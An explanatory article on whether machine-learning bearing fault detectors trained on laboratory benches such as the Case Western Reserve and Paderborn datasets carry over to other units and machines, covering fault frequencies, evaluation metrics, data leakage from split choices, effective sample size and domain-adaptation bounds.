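# Do machine-learning fault detectors carry over to other machines of the same design? What laboratory test benches can and cannot show

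## How fault detectors are built and tested on a bench

Fault detection in rotating machinery means recognising damage in bearings, gearboxes, pumps and similar equipment from the outside, usually from vibration, before the part fails. An engineer can do this by searching a frequency spectrum for known patterns. With machine learning, a program instead receives recordings with labels such as "healthy" or "inner-ring damage" and adjusts its parameters until its outputs match the labels. It can then label new recordings. Most of this research concerns rolling bearings. This focus has some justification, since statistics cited in *Condition Monitoring of Bearing Damage in Electromechanical Drive Systems* (Lessmeier, Kimotho and colleagues, 2016) attribute 40 to 70% of failures in electric drives and motors to bearing damage.

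Industrial records contain few examples of damage, because most bearings last a long time and maintenance crews replace suspect ones before they fail. Researchers therefore get most of their labelled recordings from test benches, which are laboratory rigs that run a component or a whole machine at a set speed and load while sensors record it. A combination of speed, load and torque is called an operating condition, and one physical specimen of a design, such as a particular bearing or motor, is called a unit. Models built from bench data are usually trained on recordings of a few dozen bearings in a single machine, so their users need to know whether they will detect damage in other units.

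### One bearing and its recordings

Bearing KA04, for example, is a standard type 6203 ball bearing from a public collection at Paderborn University in Germany. A life test under excess load left a patch of pitting, no more than 2 mm long, on its outer ring. Lessmeier and colleagues mounted it in a housing on their bench, pressed on it with a force of 1,000 newtons and turned the shaft at 1,500 revolutions per minute. An accelerometer on the housing measured vibration 64,000 times a second, so each four-second recording holds 256,000 numbers. The team made twenty recordings, then twenty more at each of three other operating conditions. For these they lowered one setting at a time: the speed to 900 revolutions per minute, the load torque from 0.7 to 0.1 newton-metres, or the force to 400 newtons.

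Most models take in much less than four seconds at once, so researchers then cut each recording into windows. *Towards a more realistic evaluation of machine learning models* (Vieira, Bauler and colleagues, 2025) uses one-second windows without overlap, which gives 320 windows from KA04. *Leakage-Safe, Reproducible Benchmarking for Vibration-Based Fault Diagnosis* (Knap, Jachymczyk and Lalik, 2026) uses windows of 8,192 readings, about an eighth of a second, and overlaps neighbouring windows in the test data by half. This gives 4,880 examples of outer-ring damage from KA04 alone, all from the same patch of pitting.

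### The frequencies of a damaged ring

A ball that rolls over a pit knocks the surrounding structure slightly, and the knocks repeat at a rate that depends on the bearing's geometry. Let N be the number of balls, d their diameter, D the pitch diameter (the diameter of the circle through the ball centres), a the contact angle and S the number of shaft turns per second. An article in *Instrumentation & Measurement Magazine* makes the usual assumptions that the outer ring stands still, the inner ring turns with the shaft, and the balls roll without sliding.

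Where a ball touches the outer ring, its surface is momentarily at rest. On the opposite side it moves with the inner raceway, at a speed of π(D − d cos a)S. The centre of the ball lies halfway between the two points and moves at half that speed, round a circle of length πD. The balls, and the cage that spaces them, therefore complete C turns per second:

C = (S/2) × (1 − (d/D) cos a)

A pit on the outer ring stays where it is, and all N balls pass it in each turn of the cage. The outer-race fault frequency is

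O = N × C = (N × S/2) × (1 − (d/D) cos a)

A pit on the inner ring travels with the shaft, faster than the balls, so the balls meet it at a rate set by the difference between the two speeds:

I = N × (S − C) = (N × S/2) × (1 + (d/D) cos a)

The 6203 bearings at Paderborn have 8 balls of 6.75 mm, a pitch diameter of 28.55 mm and a contact angle of zero. At 1,500 revolutions per minute the shaft makes 25 turns a second. The ratio d/D is 0.236, the cage turns 9.55 times a second, and the formulas give 76.4 Hz for the outer race and 123.6 Hz for the inner. The two must add up to N × S, here 200, which serves as a check. Lessmeier and colleagues measured 76.25 Hz on KA04 and 123.3 Hz on KI18, a bearing with pitting on its inner ring. The instrument maker NI notes in *Calculate Characteristic Frequencies and Orders* that the equations assume no slippage. Real balls slip a little, and a four-second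 recording resolves frequency only in steps of 0.25 Hz, so the agreement is about as close as can be expected.

These peaks hardly show in an ordinary spectrum. Each knock is brief and weak, and the sensor mostly picks up the ringing that it sets off in the bearing, the housing and the sensor mounting, at much higher frequencies. Engineers recover the rate of the knocks by envelope analysis, which *Improved Order Tracking in Vibration Data Utilizing Variable Frequency Drive Signature* describes in three steps. They filter the signal to keep a band in which the structure rings, trace the outline of the ringing as it swells and dies away, and compute the spectrum of that outline, called the envelope spectrum. A pit on the inner ring passes through the loaded part of the bearing once per turn, so its knocks grow and fade with each turn. This produces extra peaks on both sides of 123 Hz, spaced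 25 Hz apart.

The two parts of this signal, the knock rate and the ringing, differ in how much they change from one machine to another. The knock rate depends on geometry and speed, so at a given speed it is nearly the same for every bearing of a type. Paderborn's bearings came from three manufacturers, and their fault frequencies differ by no more than 1 to 2%. The ringing depends on the transfer function, which describes how strongly the structure between the fault and the sensor amplifies or damps each frequency. A model that has learned the ringing has therefore learned something about the bench. Analysts also choose the filter band to suit the bench. Vieira and colleagues keep 500 Hz to 10 kHz for Paderborn, while *Fault Diagnosis of Rotating Machinery Using Supervised Machine Learning Algorithms* keeps 300 Hz to 2 kHz for recordings from another rig.

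Fault frequencies also change with shaft speed. At 900 revolutions per minute, the same bearing's outer-race frequency drops to 45.8 Hz and its inner-race frequency to 74.2 Hz, which is close to its outer-race frequency at 1,500 revolutions per minute. A model without a speed reading has to tell these two faults apart by other signs, such as the extra peaks.

### Features, networks and labels

There are two common ways to assign a label to a window. The older one reduces the window to a short list of numbers, or features, that an expert has chosen, and passes them to a conventional classifier. Vieira and colleagues computed the overall strength of the vibration, its peak-to-peak range, several measures of how spiky it is, and the height of the envelope spectrum at each fault frequency and at its multiples up to the fifth. One of their classifiers was a random forest, a large set of decision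 trees that vote. Lessmeier and colleagues computed 23 features per signal, kept the 15 that best separated the classes in the vibration data, and trained seven kinds of classifier plus a majority vote among them. Such features reflect the physics of the fault, but calculating the fault frequencies requires the shaft speed and the bearing's dimensions, which a plant may not have on file.

A neural network can work without a list of features. The main network in the comparison by Vieira and colleagues has about 172,000 adjustable parameters and slides short filters, whose shapes it learns in training, along the window. It can take the raw signal, its spectrum or its envelope spectrum. Nothing in the training procedure forces the filters to respond to the knocks. Any pattern that separates the labels in the training data, including the hum of one particular motor or the ringing of one particular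 assembly, will lower the training error.

The label takes one of two forms. In the usual scheme, the model picks one class from a list such as healthy, inner ring, outer ring or ball. In a multi-label scheme, it predicts separately whether each type of fault is present, and "healthy" means that none is. Real bearings can be damaged in two places at once, as three of Paderborn's are, and no single class in that list describes them.

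### The Case Western Reserve and Paderborn benches

Two public datasets dominate this literature. The older one, usually abbreviated to CWRU, comes from Case Western Reserve University in Cleveland, Ohio. The university's *Apparatus & Procedures* describes the bench as a 2-horsepower electric motor with a torque sensor and a dynamometer, which loads the motor and measures its output. The bearings under test are the motor's own, one at the drive end of the shaft and one at the fan end. The experimenters used spark erosion to cut a single pit, 0.007 to 0.040 inches (0.18 to 1.0 mm) in diameter, into a ball or a raceway, then put the bearing back into the motor. They used SKF bearings for pits up to 0.021 inches and equivalent NTN bearings for the two largest sizes, so the largest faults are also in a different make of bearing. Accelerometers on magnetic bases recorded 12,000 readings a second,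 and also 48,000 a second for drive-end faults.

This bench provides little data on healthy bearings. Case Western Reserve University's *Normal Baseline Data* lists four recordings, one for each motor load from 0 to 3 horsepower. *Benchmarking deep learning models for bearing fault diagnosis using the CWRU dataset* (Rosa, Braga and Silva, 2024) reports that all four come from a single pair of bearings. The operating conditions also vary little. From no load to full load, the motor slows from 1,797 to 1,730 revolutions per minute, less than 4%, and the fault frequencies fall by the same proportion.

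Paderborn's collection (PU) is newer and better documented. A 425-watt motor drives a shaft through a separate module that holds one test bearing, with a flywheel and a second motor acting as the load. The team recorded motor current as well as vibration to find out whether current alone would reveal a damaged bearing. They tested 32 bearings, of which 6 were healthy, 12 had been damaged with tools, and 14 had developed damage during accelerated life tests. Running-in times for the healthy bearings ranged from one hour to more than fifty.

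The Case Western Reserve and Paderborn collections contain many recordings but few distinct faults. Matania, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Test-Training Leakage in Evaluation of Machine Learning Algorithms for Condition-Based Maintenance*, count 12 distinct faults in 416 recordings at Case Western Reserve and 26 in 2,493 at Paderborn. The 26 at Paderborn are its damaged bearings (12 plus 14).

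The count for Case Western Reserve is less settled. Matania and colleagues give no breakdown of their 12. Four pit sizes in three places (inner ring, outer ring, ball) would produce that number if a drive-end and a fan-end bearing with the same pit count as one fault. Vieira and colleagues count 20 bearings, leaving out the 0.028-inch pits. Three pit sizes in three places at two ends of the motor make 18 faulty bearings, and the healthy pair makes two more. Counts of recordings also vary. *Explainable fault and severity classification for rolling element bearings using Kolmogorov-Arnold networks* (2024) notes that some files hold one sensor's signal, most hold two and a few hold three. It keeps 101 files and treats three positions of the outer-ring pit as separate classes. Vieira and colleagues get 144 signals from their 18 faulty set-ups because they also use the sensor at the opposite end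 of the motor, where the bearing is healthy. Whichever count is used, the number of distinct damaged bearings is in the low tens.

### A new bearing, a second machine, a machine in service

The Cleveland collection uses one motor and the Paderborn collection one bearing module, so each can at most test a model on a new component in the same bench. The test bearing is new to the model, while the housing, sensor, motor and foundation stay the same. Even this test is difficult, because changing a bearing means taking the rig apart, and Matania and colleagues note that reassembly often alters the vibration in ways unrelated to the fault. Vieira and colleagues recommend the test with a real situation in mind, in which a machine runs for years and its bearings get replaced. The test matches that situation only loosely, because a plant would need recordings of several damaged bearings from that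 same machine before it could train such a model.

Two machines of the same design are built from identical drawings, but their castings, bolts, alignment and sensor positions differ slightly, and so do their transfer functions. A manufacturer that wants to train one detector and ship it with every pump of a model line therefore needs to test the detector on a second machine of the same design. Neither the Case Western Reserve data nor the Paderborn data can be used for this test. Training on the first and testing on the second is not a substitute, because the two rigs differ in design, bearing type, speed and sampling rate all at once.

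In service, speed and load also vary irregularly, neighbouring equipment adds its own vibration, and nobody has chosen the type or size of the damage. Lessmeier and colleagues wrote in 2016 that they therefore expected lower accuracy in industrial applications with different electromechanical systems than on their own bench.

### Accuracy, macro-F1 and AUROC

Accuracy, the share of cases that a model labels correctly, is misleading when one class is rare. *A Robust Deep Learning System for Motor Bearing Fault Detection* (2023) uses 60 drive-end fault files from Case Western Reserve and the 4 healthy ones. Labelling every file faulty would be correct for 60 of the 64, an accuracy of 94%.

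Macro-F1 gives the always-faulty rule a score of only 0.48. It is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, where F1 is twice the number of correct detections, divided by that same figure plus the false alarms and the misses. For the class "faulty", the rule has 60 correct detections, 4 false alarms and no misses, so its F1 is 120/124, or 0.97. For the class "healthy", it has no correct detections, so its F1 is 0. Some papers instead report balanced accuracy, the average share of each class that the model gets right, which would be 50% for the same rule.

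Both scores need a yes or no, but most models produce a number that someone must compare with a threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is calculated from the numbers themselves, without choosing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen faulty case gets a higher number than a randomly chosen healthy one. Suppose two faulty bearings get 0.9 and 0.4, and two healthy ones get 0.6 and 0.2. The faulty bearing has the higher number in three of the four faulty-healthy pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5. For a multi-label model, authors usually average the AUROC over the fault types.

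AUROC does not depend on how common faults are, which makes it useful for comparing benches. For the same reason, it can overstate how well a detector will work in a plant, where faults are rare. If 10 of 1,000 bearings in service are damaged, a detector that catches 90% of faults and raises an alarm on 5% of healthy bearings will find 9 damaged bearings and send the maintenance crew to about 50 sound ones. On a bench where most bearings are faulty, the same detector would look excellent because few of its alarms would be false.

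### Ways of splitting the data

Each of these scores depends on which recordings the researcher kept out of training. Data leakage occurs when information passes between training and test data and makes a test score better than performance on new cases. Some leaks are procedural, as when a researcher scales the signals with averages that include the test data, or tries many model settings and reports the one with the best test score. Researchers should instead tune the settings on a separate validation set. The larger leak in this field comes from the choice of what to divide between training and test data, and the bearing KA04 can illustrate each option.

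| Split | KA04 in training | In the test | What training and test share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segment-wise | Seconds 1 to 3 of a recording | Second 4 of that recording | The bearing, the condition and the recording |
| Repetition-wise | Recordings 1 to 16 at one condition | Recordings 17 to 20 at that condition | The bearing and the condition |
| Condition-wise | All recordings at 1,500 revolutions per minute | All recordings at 900 | The bearing |
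| Unit-wise | All recordings | None; another bearing, such as KA30, takes its place | The bench |

Vieira and colleagues describe all four splits and call the last one bearing-wise. In the first three, a model can score well by recognising KA04 itself, since all data from KA04 carry the same label. A condition-wise split tests the model at a new speed or load but on the same physical pit as in training, though researchers often present it as a test of generalisation. Scores fall, often steeply, when the test bearings were not used in training. The best macro-F1 that Knap and colleagues obtained was 1.000 for a new load at Case Western Reserve and 0.355 for new bearings at Paderborn, although these figures also come from different benches.

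Some researchers split the data by fault size, for instance by training on small pits and testing on larger ones. In the Case Western Reserve data, this means no faulty bearing appears in both the training and test sets, because each pit size is on a different bearing. In a dataset that follows one bearing from healthy to slightly damaged to badly damaged, the same split would put that bearing in both sets.

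The healthy class at Case Western Reserve cannot be divided this way because it has only one pair of bearings. As Rosa and colleagues point out, any division of that pair's recordings puts the same bearings in training and test. They avoid the problem with the multi-label scheme, in which the healthy pair appears only in the test and bearings with other faults serve as the "no" examples for each fault type in training. Vieira and colleagues train with the healthy bearing at one end of the motor and test with the healthy bearing at the other. This keeps the units apart, but it changes both the bearing and its position on the motor at once.

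## Why thousands of recordings from one unit say little about the next: the theory

A unit-wise split leaves a researcher with a few dozen bearings, whereas a segment-wise split gives thousands of windows. The reason to accept the smaller sample starts with the path a vibration takes from the fault to the sensor.

### The path from the fault to the sensor

A recording contains the knocks of the fault after the machine has reshaped them. At each frequency f, the recorded signal Y is the knocking force F multiplied by the transfer function H, plus noise W from everything else that moves:

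Y(f) = H(f) × F(f) + W(f)

F is nearly the same for two bearings of one type with equal pits at the same speed, but H differs even between machines of one design because of small differences in castings, press fits, bolts and sensor mounting. A bolt's tension, for example, determines how stiff the joint is and how much it slips. *Full-field laser-Doppler-vibrometry FRF dataset for a four-bolt aluminum plate under bolt-torque variation* (2026) explains that changes in either shift a structure's resonances.

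Small shifts in resonance frequency have large effects because resonances are narrow. A simple resonance at 3,000 Hz with 1% damping amplifies a force at that frequency about 50 times. If the next machine's resonance is 4% higher, at 3,120 Hz, the same force at 3,000 Hz is amplified only about 13 times, so an identical fault produces a signal about a quarter as strong at that frequency.

A 4% difference in natural frequency between units of the same design is realistic. *On the hierarchical Bayesian modelling of frequency response functions* (Dardeno, Worden and colleagues, 2023) cites tests of six carbon-fibre tubes made to the same specification, whose natural frequencies varied by up to 4%. In another test it cites, loosening several bolts to hand tightness changed an aluminium frame's natural frequencies by up to 8%. Warming a polyethylene-fibre beam from −10 to 60 °C lowered its first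 natural frequency by 12%.

Cars provide much larger samples. Kompella and Bernhard (1993), in *Measurement of the Statistical Variation of Structural-Acoustic Characteristics of Automotive Vehicles*, measured 99 Isuzu Rodeos and 57 Isuzu pickup trucks, nominally identical within each model. They also measured one reference vehicle repeatedly, and its transfer functions varied by 2 to 4 decibels (dB). On this logarithmic scale, 6 dB is a doubling of amplitude and 20 dB is a factor of ten. Across the fleet, the variation reached 5 to 10 dB. Bernhard (1996), in *The Limits of Predictability Due to Manufacturing and Environmentally Induced Uncertainty*, reported a spread of 20 dB or more above 200 Hz among 98 of the Rodeos, for the path from a wheel to the driver's ear. Both figures are well above the variation in repeated measurements of one car. Plunt, in *Generic Limitations of Vibro-Acoustic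 Prediction Methods for Product Noise*, gives 5 to 8 dB as common for mass-produced vehicles, aircraft, ships and appliances.

None of these products is a pump or a motor. Bernhard found that the scatter grows with frequency, and engineers look for bearing faults at high frequencies, often in the kilohertz range. He also expected the scatter to begin at higher frequencies in structures that are stiffer or lighter than a car, so his decibel figures don't apply directly to a small motor. In one of his examples, which is closer to a bearing housing, a colleague at Purdue University repeatedly took apart and rebolted a pair of beams, taking care to reproduce the bolt torque and alignment. The share of vibration that the joint reflected at 3,100 Hz still changed significantly.

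These harmless differences can look like damage. *Modelling variability in vibration-based PBSHM via a generalised population form* (2022), a study of nominally identical structures, warns that such differences can trigger a false alarm or hide slight damage.

Matania, Klein and Bortman (2022), in *Transfer Across Different Machines by Transfer Function Estimation*, tested how a changed transfer function alone affects a neural network trained to estimate the size of a tooth fault in a gearbox. They passed the test signals through a simulated transfer function that represented a new machine, and the average error was worse than the 33% they give for random guessing. When they corrected the training signals for the new transfer function, which they estimated from a healthy recording, the error fell to 16.9% with an existing method and to 5.3% with their own. The experiment comes close to isolating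 the effect of the transfer function, because the test signals came from the same gearbox as the training signals and the team's only other change was to add noise a tenth as strong as a healthy signal. They attribute the small remaining gap between their own method's test and validation errors to this noise. The experiment does not establish how much two machines of one design would differ, because the team simulated the new transfer function instead of measuring it on a second gearbox.

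### One fault in one unit

Suppose a bench has one healthy bearing and one with a pit. The average difference between their recordings is the effect of the pit plus the effect of everything else that differs between the two bearings and their assemblies. Taking more recordings gives a more precise estimate of this sum but cannot separate its two parts.

The healthy class at Case Western Reserve is in this position, because its recordings all come from one pair of bearings. The problem is slightly less severe for the fault classes, because several bearings share each label, but each combination of pit size and location has only one bearing at each end of the motor.

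Researchers can separate label from unit by testing several units per class, or by recording one unit before and after it becomes damaged. Vieira and colleagues point out that in the second case, recognising the bearing no longer helps the model, since the same bearing appears under both labels. This works best if the bearing stays mounted while the damage grows, because removing it to cut a pit and then reassembling the machine changes the transfer function along with the label.

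### How many cases ten thousand windows are worth

A simple model shows how much each new recording adds. Let the score be whatever number a researcher wants to average, such as a detector's output, or 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For recording j of unit i:

score(i, j) = mean + unit effect(i) + recording effect(i, j)

The unit effect is the same in every recording of that unit, while the recording effect is new each time. Write V for the variance of the unit effects across the fleet and R for the variance of the recording effects. With m units and n recordings of each, the variance of the average score is

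V/m + R/(m × n)

Extra recordings shrink the second part only. The first part shrinks only with extra units.

Statisticians who study patients grouped by doctor, or pupils grouped by school, have the same problem. They summarise it with the within-unit correlation, r = V/(V + R), which is 0 if units do not differ and 1 if all recordings of a unit give the same score. Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce (2004), in *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient*, use it to calculate an effective sample size, the number of independent cases that would be equally informative:

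effective sample size = (m × n) / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

Ten units with 1,000 windows each and a correlation of 0.5 between windows from the same unit give 10,000/500.5, or about 20 independent cases. A million windows from each unit would still give about 20, because the total cannot exceed m/r, the number of units divided by the correlation. Ten more units would double it to about 40.

| Within-unit correlation | 10 units, 1 window each | 10 units, 10 windows each | 10 units, 1,000 windows each |
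|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 53 | 99 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 18 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 11 | 11 |

A small effective sample makes a test score less precise. If a detector labels 90% of 10,000 independent windows correctly, the 95% margin of error is about 0.6 percentage points. With an effective sample of 20, it is about 13 points.

Even a weak correlation between windows from the same unit matters when each unit supplies many windows. *The intracluster correlation coefficient in cluster randomisation*, a statistics note in the medical journal *BMJ*, uses a correlation of 0.019 from a study of X-ray referrals by general practices. With 50 referrals per practice, a trial would need almost twice as many patients as one that randomised patients individually. With 1,000 windows per bearing, the same correlation would make 10,000 windows equivalent to about 500 independent ones.

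Killip and colleagues describe a trial that needed 128 independent patients and had 4 doctors recruit 32 each. Because patients of the same doctor had a correlation of 0.017, the 128 patients provided only as much information as 84 independent ones. The trial could have made up the shortfall by recruiting almost 80 patients per doctor, 320 in all, or by using 16 doctors with 10 patients each, 160 in all. The same choice is harder for bench researchers, because a new recording takes seconds and a new damaged bearing may take days of work.

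The formula assumes that any two recordings of a unit are equally alike. Neighbouring windows of one recording are probably more alike than recordings at different loads, so real data have several levels, with windows inside recordings, recordings inside bearings, and bearings inside a machine. A single bench has only one machine, and its effect is the same in every training and test recording, so no analysis of the data can estimate how much that effect would vary between machines. This is why Vieira and colleagues recommend that no machine appear in both the training and test data when a model is meant for machines it was not trained on.

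### When a detector has not yet failed

Some bench tests end without a single error, and then there is no observed variation to analyse. A different calculation puts a limit on the failure rate. Suppose a detector misses the fault in a fraction p of all damaged units in a fleet. The chance that it gets m randomly chosen units right in a row is (1 − p) raised to the power m. If that chance is below 5%, the test is evidence against p at the usual 95% confidence level. The largest failure rate still compatible with a perfect record is therefore

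p = 1 − 0.05^(1/m)

After one unit without a miss, the miss rate could be as high as 95%. The limit falls to 45% after 5 such units, 14% after 20 and 5% after 59. For larger samples, it is close to 3/m. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication.

Missed faults and false alarms need separate counts. If a detector trained elsewhere labelled all 32 Paderborn bearings correctly, the 26 damaged ones would show with 95% confidence that its miss rate was at most 11%, but the 6 healthy ones would show only that its false-alarm rate was at most 39%.

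The count m must also refer to the right kind of unit. If 20 new bearings are tested on the bench that supplied the training data, m is 20 for new bearings but zero for a second machine of the same design, so the limit for that machine is 100%.

All of this assumes that the tested units are a random sample of the fleet, and bench specimens rarely are. Researchers choose them because a supplier had them in stock, because a drill could reach the raceway, or because an overloaded bearing failed within the time available. A detector could find the fault in 59 out of 59 specimens with machined pits and still miss far more than 5% of the faults that develop in service, because the formula does not account for how the specimens were chosen.

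### Forty-eight simulated bearings

Vieira and colleagues simulated bearing data for which they knew the best achievable accuracy, so any higher score had to come from leakage. The simulation has 48 bearings, 24 healthy and 24 faulty, with 40 samples from each bearing. Each sample has 51 features. Three are fault features, which average 1.5 if the bearing is faulty and 0 if it is healthy. The other 48 are identity features, one per bearing. Each averages 8 in samples from its own bearing and 0 in all others, whatever the bearing's condition. Every feature has random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

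For a bearing that was not in the training data, only the three fault features are informative. With equal numbers of healthy and faulty bearings, the best rule picks the condition under which the observed values are more probable. The logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities is 1.5 × (sum of the three features) − 3 × 1.5²/2, which is positive exactly when the average of the three features is above 0.75, halfway between the means of the two conditions. Averaging three features reduces the noise to 1/√3, or 0.577, so the threshold lies 0.75/0.577 = 1.30 standard deviations from either mean. A normal variable falls on the correct side of that threshold 90.3% of the time, which is therefore the highest accuracy any classifier can reach on single samples from new bearings.

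A classifier can do much better on samples from bearings it was trained on. The feature for bearing 17 is about 8 when the sample comes from bearing 17 and about 0 otherwise, so a threshold of 4 fails only about 3 times in 100,000. A classifier that has learned which bearings were faulty can then label a sample by identifying the bearing it came from.

The team compared logistic regression, which adds up all the features with a learned weight for each, with a decision tree limited to three successive yes-or-no checks, each on a single feature. They tested the same trained models on samples from the training bearings and from new bearings. On the training bearings, both scored above 90.3%, with logistic regression ahead. On new bearings, the decision tree was better whenever training had included four or more bearings, so a researcher who chose a model using the leaky test would have chosen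 the wrong one. Logistic regression can memorise every bearing by giving each its own weight. A check on an identity feature can pick out only one bearing, so when there are many bearings, a tree with three checks does better to use the fault features.

Adding training bearings raised the accuracy on new bearings and narrowed the gap between the two tests. Memorising becomes less useful as the number of bearings grows, because a feature that identifies one bearing helps only with that bearing, while a fault feature helps with all of them.

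The simulation exaggerates the effect of bearing identity. The team chose to make the identity signal five times as strong as the fault signal, and real bearings do not have a separate feature that holds their identity. The team also saw inflated scores on real recordings, which suggests that the mechanism does not depend on these choices. In another respect, the simulation is too easy, because every faulty bearing has the same fault features apart from fresh noise. Averaging the 40 samples of a new bearing would therefore make errors extremely rare. If each bearing also shifted the average of its fault features by a random amount that was the same in all its recordings, with the same standard deviation as the noise (0.577), the within-unit correlation would be 0.5. The best accuracy on one sample would then drop to 82%, and even unlimited recordings of the new bearing would raise it only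 to 90%.

### A bound on the error on a new machine

The simulation deals with new bearings on one bench. For a move to another machine, the standard result comes from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. They call the data on which a model trains the source domain and the data on which it must work the target domain. Here, the source is the bench and the target is a second machine. Let H be the set of all classifiers that a training method could produce, such as every setting of one network's parameters. For any classifier h in H:

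target error(h) ≤ source error(h) + ½ × divergence + λ

To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier in H with the smallest sum of errors on the two machines, and call that sum λ. On the second machine, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate there is at most their disagreement rate on the bench plus half the divergence, by Ben-David and colleagues' definition of divergence. On the bench, they can disagree only where one of them is wrong. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

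The source error is the share of bench cases that h gets wrong. A unit-wise split gives a fair estimate of it for new bearings on the same bench. Most papers on fault detection report only this term.

The divergence measures how much the two machines' recordings differ in ways that affect the classifiers in H. Any two of these classifiers disagree on some share of the bench recordings and some share of the second machine's recordings. The divergence is twice the largest gap between these two shares over all pairs of classifiers, so half of it lies between 0 and 1. Calculating it requires no labels. Ben-David and colleagues describe a practical way to approximate such a divergence by training a classifier to identify which machine a recording came from. If it cannot, the two sets of recordings are similar by this measure. This requires recordings from the second machine, but healthy, unlabelled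 ones are easy to collect.

Estimating the divergence from a finite sample adds another term. With q unlabelled recordings from each machine, it is

4 × √((2d × log(2q) + log(2/δ)) / q)

where d, the VC dimension, measures how flexible the classifiers in H are, and δ is the accepted risk that the bound fails. With d = 100, which is modest, q = 10,000 and δ = 5%, the term is about 1.8. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing at that size. The formula also assumes independent recordings, which 10,000 windows from one machine are not. Its value to an engineer therefore lies in the list of things that can go wrong, and hardly ever in the number it produces.

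No bench can measure λ, which is small if a single classifier in H works on both machines. Measuring it requires recordings of known faults on the second machine. A large λ rules out success, because the errors of any classifier in H on the two machines add up to at least λ. If λ is 0.30 and the bench error is 0.01, the error on the second machine is at least 0.29. Attempts to avoid λ have not removed the need for labels from both machines. *On f-Divergence Principled Domain Adaptation* (2024) describes bounds that replace λ with the error that one domain's correct labelling rule makes on the other, but calculating that error also requires labels from both domains.

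There is a good argument that λ is small for two machines of the same design, because their bearings have the same geometry and a rule based on the knock rate should work on both. This helps only if H contains such a rule and training finds it. If the classifiers mostly respond to the ringing, the same pattern may indicate damage on one machine and be normal on the other, in which case no single classifier of that kind works for both.

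Processing the recordings until those from the two machines look alike reduces the divergence, but this may not be enough when no classifier has a low error on both domains, according to *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020). The processing may even raise λ. In the worst case, it could map healthy recordings from the new machine onto faulty ones from the bench, and faulty onto healthy, so that the two sets match perfectly and every label is wrong. *Joint Contrastive Learning for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2020) cites an experiment, unrelated to machinery, in which a network trained to make two domains look alike had a much higher combined error than an ordinary pre-trained one.

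### The size of the unit effect

The formulas depend on how much the score varies from unit to unit, which only experiments can measure. Tumer and Huff's experiment at NASA's Ames Research Center, described in *Evaluating Manufacturing and Assembly Errors in Rotating Machinery to Enhance Component Performance*, allows a rough estimate. They mounted three normal ball bearings in turn on a desktop rig, installed each one three times under a strict reassembly protocol, and recorded every installation 11 times at each of three speeds, for a total of 297 recordings.

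They analysed the logarithm of the total vibration power. Speed had by far the largest effect. The differences between bearings depended on speed (p = 0.019), but neither bearing (p = 0.117) nor reassembly (p = 0.51) had a significant effect on its own. The 297 recordings did little to strengthen the test of bearings, because it compared only three bearings. In the same paper, Tumer and Huff report that the vibration power of a helicopter transmission on a test rig changed significantly after mechanics reinstalled a gear, so reassembly may matter more in heavier machinery than it did on the desktop rig.

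The paper's table of variances implies that, at a fixed speed, differences between bearings account for about 45% of the variance in log power, reassembly for about 10%, and differences between repeats for the remaining 45% (its text does not give these percentages). Two recordings of the same installed bearing therefore have a correlation of about 0.55, close to the 0.5 in the worked example above.

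That figure is very uncertain. If unit effects follow a normal distribution, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the value estimated from three units. Ten units would narrow the range to between 0.7 and 1.8 times. Dardeno and colleagues get more precise estimates from a few units by assuming that their natural frequencies come from a shared distribution, and estimating that distribution together with each unit's values. They applied this to four nominally identical helicopter blades, and data from two of them made the estimates for the other two, which had sparse data, more precise. All four blades were healthy, however, so the method describes how healthy units differ, not how a fault appears in each.

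A score based on the knock rate may vary less from bearing to bearing than one based on total power. Engineers therefore have to measure the unit effect separately for each detector, on several units whose condition they know.

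## Public bench recordings re-analysed with the units kept apart

Public datasets record which bearing produced which file, so researchers can measure part of the unit effect without building a new bench. They split the recordings once with every bearing in both the training and test sets and once with each bearing in only one set, then compare the scores. The second split leaves fewer bearings to train on, which would probably lower the score on any test. The drop in score therefore reflects both a fairer test and poorer training. Vieira and colleagues separated the two effects by training a network once and changing only the test data.

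### One trained network, several test sets

The team took 6 healthy bearings from the Paderborn collection and the 11 in which a life test had damaged a single ring. Each of 20 random splits put 11 bearings in training (4 healthy, 4 with inner-ring damage and 3 with outer-ring damage) and kept the other 6 out. They trained the network on three of the four operating conditions, using the first three quarters of 15 of the 20 repeated recordings at each condition, and withheld the rest of the data from the 11 training bearings.

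The leaky test sets came from data withheld from training: the last quarter of each training recording, the five unused repetitions, and the unused condition. Another test set contained only the six bearings that were absent from training. The team tested the same network on every set, so any difference between two scores had to come from the test data. They fixed the learning rate and the number of passes through the data in advance, so that tuning could not favour one test over another.

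With raw vibration signals, the average AUROC was 0.99 on unused repetitions from the training bearings, 0.87 on the same bearings at a condition not used in training, and 0.54 on new bearings, which is little better than guessing. Testing only on the unused repetitions would have made the detector look nearly perfect, even though they were whole recordings kept out of training.

The table gives the same comparison for three kinds of input and for two other benches.

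| Bench and input | New bearings | Training bearings, new condition or damage level | Training bearings, new repetition | Later part of the training recordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paderborn, raw signal | 0.54 | 0.87 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Paderborn, spectrum | 0.61 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Paderborn, envelope spectrum | 0.77 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Case Western Reserve, raw signal | 0.63 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
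| Case Western Reserve, spectrum | 0.64 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| Case Western Reserve, envelope spectrum | 0.64 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |
| Ottawa, raw signal | 0.87 | 0.90 | – | 1.00 |
| Ottawa, spectrum | 0.90 | 0.94 | – | 1.00 |
| Ottawa, envelope spectrum | 0.87 | 0.94 | – | 1.00 |

The Paderborn scores varied a lot around their averages. On new bearings, the raw-signal score had a standard deviation of 0.18 across the 20 splits. Each test set has only two bearings per class, so the score for inner-ring damage depends on how the two bearings with that damage rank against the four others, which makes eight pairs. If all windows from one bearing get similar scores, one pair in the wrong order lowers the inner-ring score by 0.125.

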